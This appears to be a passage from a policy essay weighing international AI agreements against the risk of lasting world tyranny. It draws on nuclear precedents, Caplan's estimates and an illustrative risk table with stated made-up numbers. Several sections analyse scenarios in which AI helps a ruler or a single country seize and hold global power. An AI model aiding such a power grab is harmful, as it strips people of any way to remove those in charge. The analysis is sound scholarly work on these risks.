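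Even if Fuhrmann is right about the danger, the treaty is responsible for only part of it. President Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace, the American programme of nuclear sharing, in 1953, fifteen years before countries could sign the treaty. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann's study of more than 2,000 agreements from 1950 to 2000, also found that suppliers mostly helped their allies, their enemies' enemies and, if they were democracies, other democracies, all of which they would have had reason to do without any treaty.

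Civil nuclear power has also saved lives. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen (2013) estimated that it had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution, mostly by replacing coal. Governments that offered to share AI in return for restraint would face the same choice. The offer would attract members and spread the benefits, but members could also learn from it how to build what the agreement was meant to prevent.

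### Who can remove the people in charge?

Jeremy Rabkin, who defends national sovereignty, argues that people can't vote meaningfully until they know who belongs to the voting group. In a worldwide vote, even the method of counting would be contentious. In the UN General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. If votes were allocated by population instead, India and China would together hold more than a third of them.

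European Union countries have settled a similar question by treaty. Each member of the European Parliament from Malta represents about 90,000 people, while each German member represents nearly 900,000. Voters nevertheless know the rules, and governments accept the results. It is therefore possible to define a global electorate. Rabkin's argument is strongest against bodies that claim to represent humanity without explaining how people could vote them out.

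In *Can International Organizations Be Democratic?* (1999), the American political scientist Robert Dahl pointed out that citizens have little control over foreign policy even in established democracies, because the subjects are remote and few people follow them. He argued that they would have even less control over an international body, whose officials answer to governments that answer to parliaments that answer to voters. People also accept losing a vote more readily if they feel that they belong to the same community as the winners, and most people don't feel this about the whole world. Dahl described international organisations as systems of bargaining among officials. He wanted people to count the loss of democratic control as a disadvantage of these organisations, though he did not want to abolish them.

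Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane (2005) replied to this kind of pessimism in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, arguing that elections are only one way to restrain power. Governments can cut an organisation's money, courts can rule against it, other organisations can refuse to work with it, and journalists can damage its reputation. In the 1990s, for example, the US Congress withheld dues from the UN until it reformed its finances. But such penalties give the most influence to whoever pays the most. They also work only for abuses that outsiders can see, a serious limitation if the organisation handles military secrets.

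Elected politicians can also refuse to join. In 1999 the US Senate voted 51 to 48 against the treaty banning all nuclear tests, which needed a two-thirds majority in favour. But ratification gives legislators little control over what a treaty body decides years later, and governments sometimes bypass it. President Obama joined the Paris Agreement without asking the Senate, which also made it easier for President Trump to leave. An agreement that expires unless parliaments renew it would give voters more control but make cooperation less dependable.

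National elections make a government accountable to its own voters, but not to foreigners harmed by its decisions. In 1954 the American bomb test Castle Bravo turned out far larger than expected, and its fallout reached inhabited atolls in the Marshall Islands and made the crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill. The United States governed the islands on behalf of the UN, but neither the islanders nor the Japanese could vote in American elections. The islanders petitioned the UN to stop the tests, but they continued until 1958. A treaty can give outsiders some influence over such decisions, even if it falls well short of democracy.

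### A tyranny without an outside world

The economist Bryan Caplan considers a much worse failure in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He asks why the most oppressive regimes of the twentieth century did not last. Nazi Germany lost a war, but the Soviet Union and China became milder after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan thinks that later leaders became unwilling to inflict so much hardship, largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. He denies that economic failure forced the two regimes to change, since both were secure while they were starving millions of people.

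A regime can keep its future leaders from learning this by cutting itself off from other countries, as Albania did under communism. But then it stops learning from them and falls behind, until they can overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma because it would have no freer neighbours. Its officials would have no better society to compare with their own, and it could stagnate for centuries without losing to a rival.

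Caplan put the chance that such a government would arise within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more at 5 per cent. His estimate was 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and 25 per cent if it fell to one. He admits that the figures involve guesswork. He also acknowledges that there is little historical evidence behind them, because the communist governments of eastern Europe fell together and so count as roughly one case.

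Caplan describes how an ordinary agreement might lead to world government. Countries tired of separate environmental treaties could adopt a single broad one, put economic pressure on those that refused to join, and set up an agency to enforce it. Since environmental rules affect the whole economy, the agency would end up running much of what governments now do at home. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* also warns that totalitarians could capture institutions built to reduce other global risks, but does not consider this particularly likely. Events since 2008 give little sign of the drift Caplan feared. Britain has left the European Union, and South Sudan, which broke away from Sudan in 2011, has joined the UN.

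Caplan's own estimates are also much less alarming for treaties than for world government. States that limit AI training or inspect one another's laboratories remain separate states, so the figure of 0.1 per cent fits them better than 25 per cent. Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan agreed that a world government would probably begin democratically, but replied that if it later decayed, no outside society would remain to show that people could live differently.

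Such a regime might also be bad at preventing other catastrophes. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade, and people in a police state are afraid to report bad news. But Caplan notes that totalitarian governments can be effective against dangers they take seriously, since they can force people to change their behaviour and concentrate a country's resources on one goal.

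### Could AI keep a ruler in power?

Every dictator so far has needed other people to carry out his orders. In August 1991, hardline communists tried to seize power in Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Trager warns that armed forces could produce autonomous weapons in large numbers, because the weapons need no human operators, and that a government could use them for targeted violence against its own people. Such a government would depend less on soldiers, who might refuse its orders.

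AI could also help dictatorships with choosing a successor, the problem that Caplan thinks brought down earlier regimes. He doubted that better surveillance would make a dictatorship last longer, because the police could already control the public and the main threat came from secret sceptics within the ruling party. An AI system that read every official's messages might find those sceptics. A ruler could also instruct it to keep enforcing his policies after his death. Both uses assume that AI systems reliably obey whoever controls them, which their developers can't yet guarantee.

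MacAskill and Moorhouse count a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the main dangers of advanced AI. This could happen without a global institution. If one country or company built superintelligence first and used it to disarm everyone else, it would become the world's only power without any treaty. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so even if it remained a democracy, nearly everyone under its control would have no vote. Supporters of an American lead can argue that courts and elections would make it a safer winner than China, but those institutions would have to survive a period in which a president no longer needed soldiers or officials to cooperate.

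Caplan doubted that a single country could win in this way, because he thought modern communications would let others copy a breakthrough before its discoverer could dominate the world. The small gap between the best AI models and the best downloadable ones supports his view, as does the fact that the United States did not conquer the world during the four years when it alone had atomic bombs. But if AI made research ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old rate. That may or may not be enough to disarm a nuclear-armed rival.

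To prevent such a monopoly, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and chip manufacturing across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. Wide access would make it harder for one group to seize power, but easier for a terrorist to misuse the technology. An agreement with mutual inspections might limit both dangers, because each country could check that no other was trying to dominate it. But an agreement that moved all advanced AI into one international laboratory could make tyranny more likely, because whoever captured the laboratory would have no equal.

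### Weighing the two risks over a century

The table uses made-up numbers to compare the risk of catastrophe with the risk of tyranny. Without cooperation, the world has a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. Cooperation halves that chance, but may add a yearly risk of lasting tyranny.

| Case | Catastrophe within 100 years | Tyranny within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 18.1% | – |
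| Cooperation, no added risk of tyranny | 9.5% | 0% |
| Cooperation, 0.05% a year | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| Cooperation, 0.1% a year | 9.5% | 9.5% |

Cooperation lowers the chance of catastrophe by 8.6 percentage points. If tyranny would be as bad as the catastrophe, an added risk of 4.9 per cent is worth accepting, but one of 9.5 per cent slightly outweighs the gain. (This counts a century with both disasters twice. If such a century counts only once, the last row is almost exactly as bad as no cooperation.)

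The answer also depends on how bad each outcome would be. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. If totalitarianism were twice as bad as the catastrophe, cooperation would stop being worthwhile at an added risk of about 0.044 per cent a year. If it were half as bad, perhaps because people could one day overthrow the regime, the limit would be about 0.19 per cent.

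Nobody knows any of these inputs, because there is no record of how often civilisations destroy themselves, how far an untried agreement would reduce the danger, or how often world governments become tyrannies. Caplan's estimate of a 25 per cent risk of tyranny in a world with one country is about 0.03 per cent a year if spread evenly over a thousand years, which would make cooperation worthwhile in this example. But this calculation combines one guess with another, and the risk could be much higher than average in the years after a world government took power.

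The table also assumes that there is no risk of tyranny without cooperation. If an unrestrained race already carried a 0.05 per cent yearly chance that the winning country would become a global despot, and an agreement replaced that risk with an equal one of its own, the agreement would not change the risk of tyranny. The comparison would then be between the lower risk of catastrophe and the agreement's ordinary drawbacks, such as delays and lost inventions.
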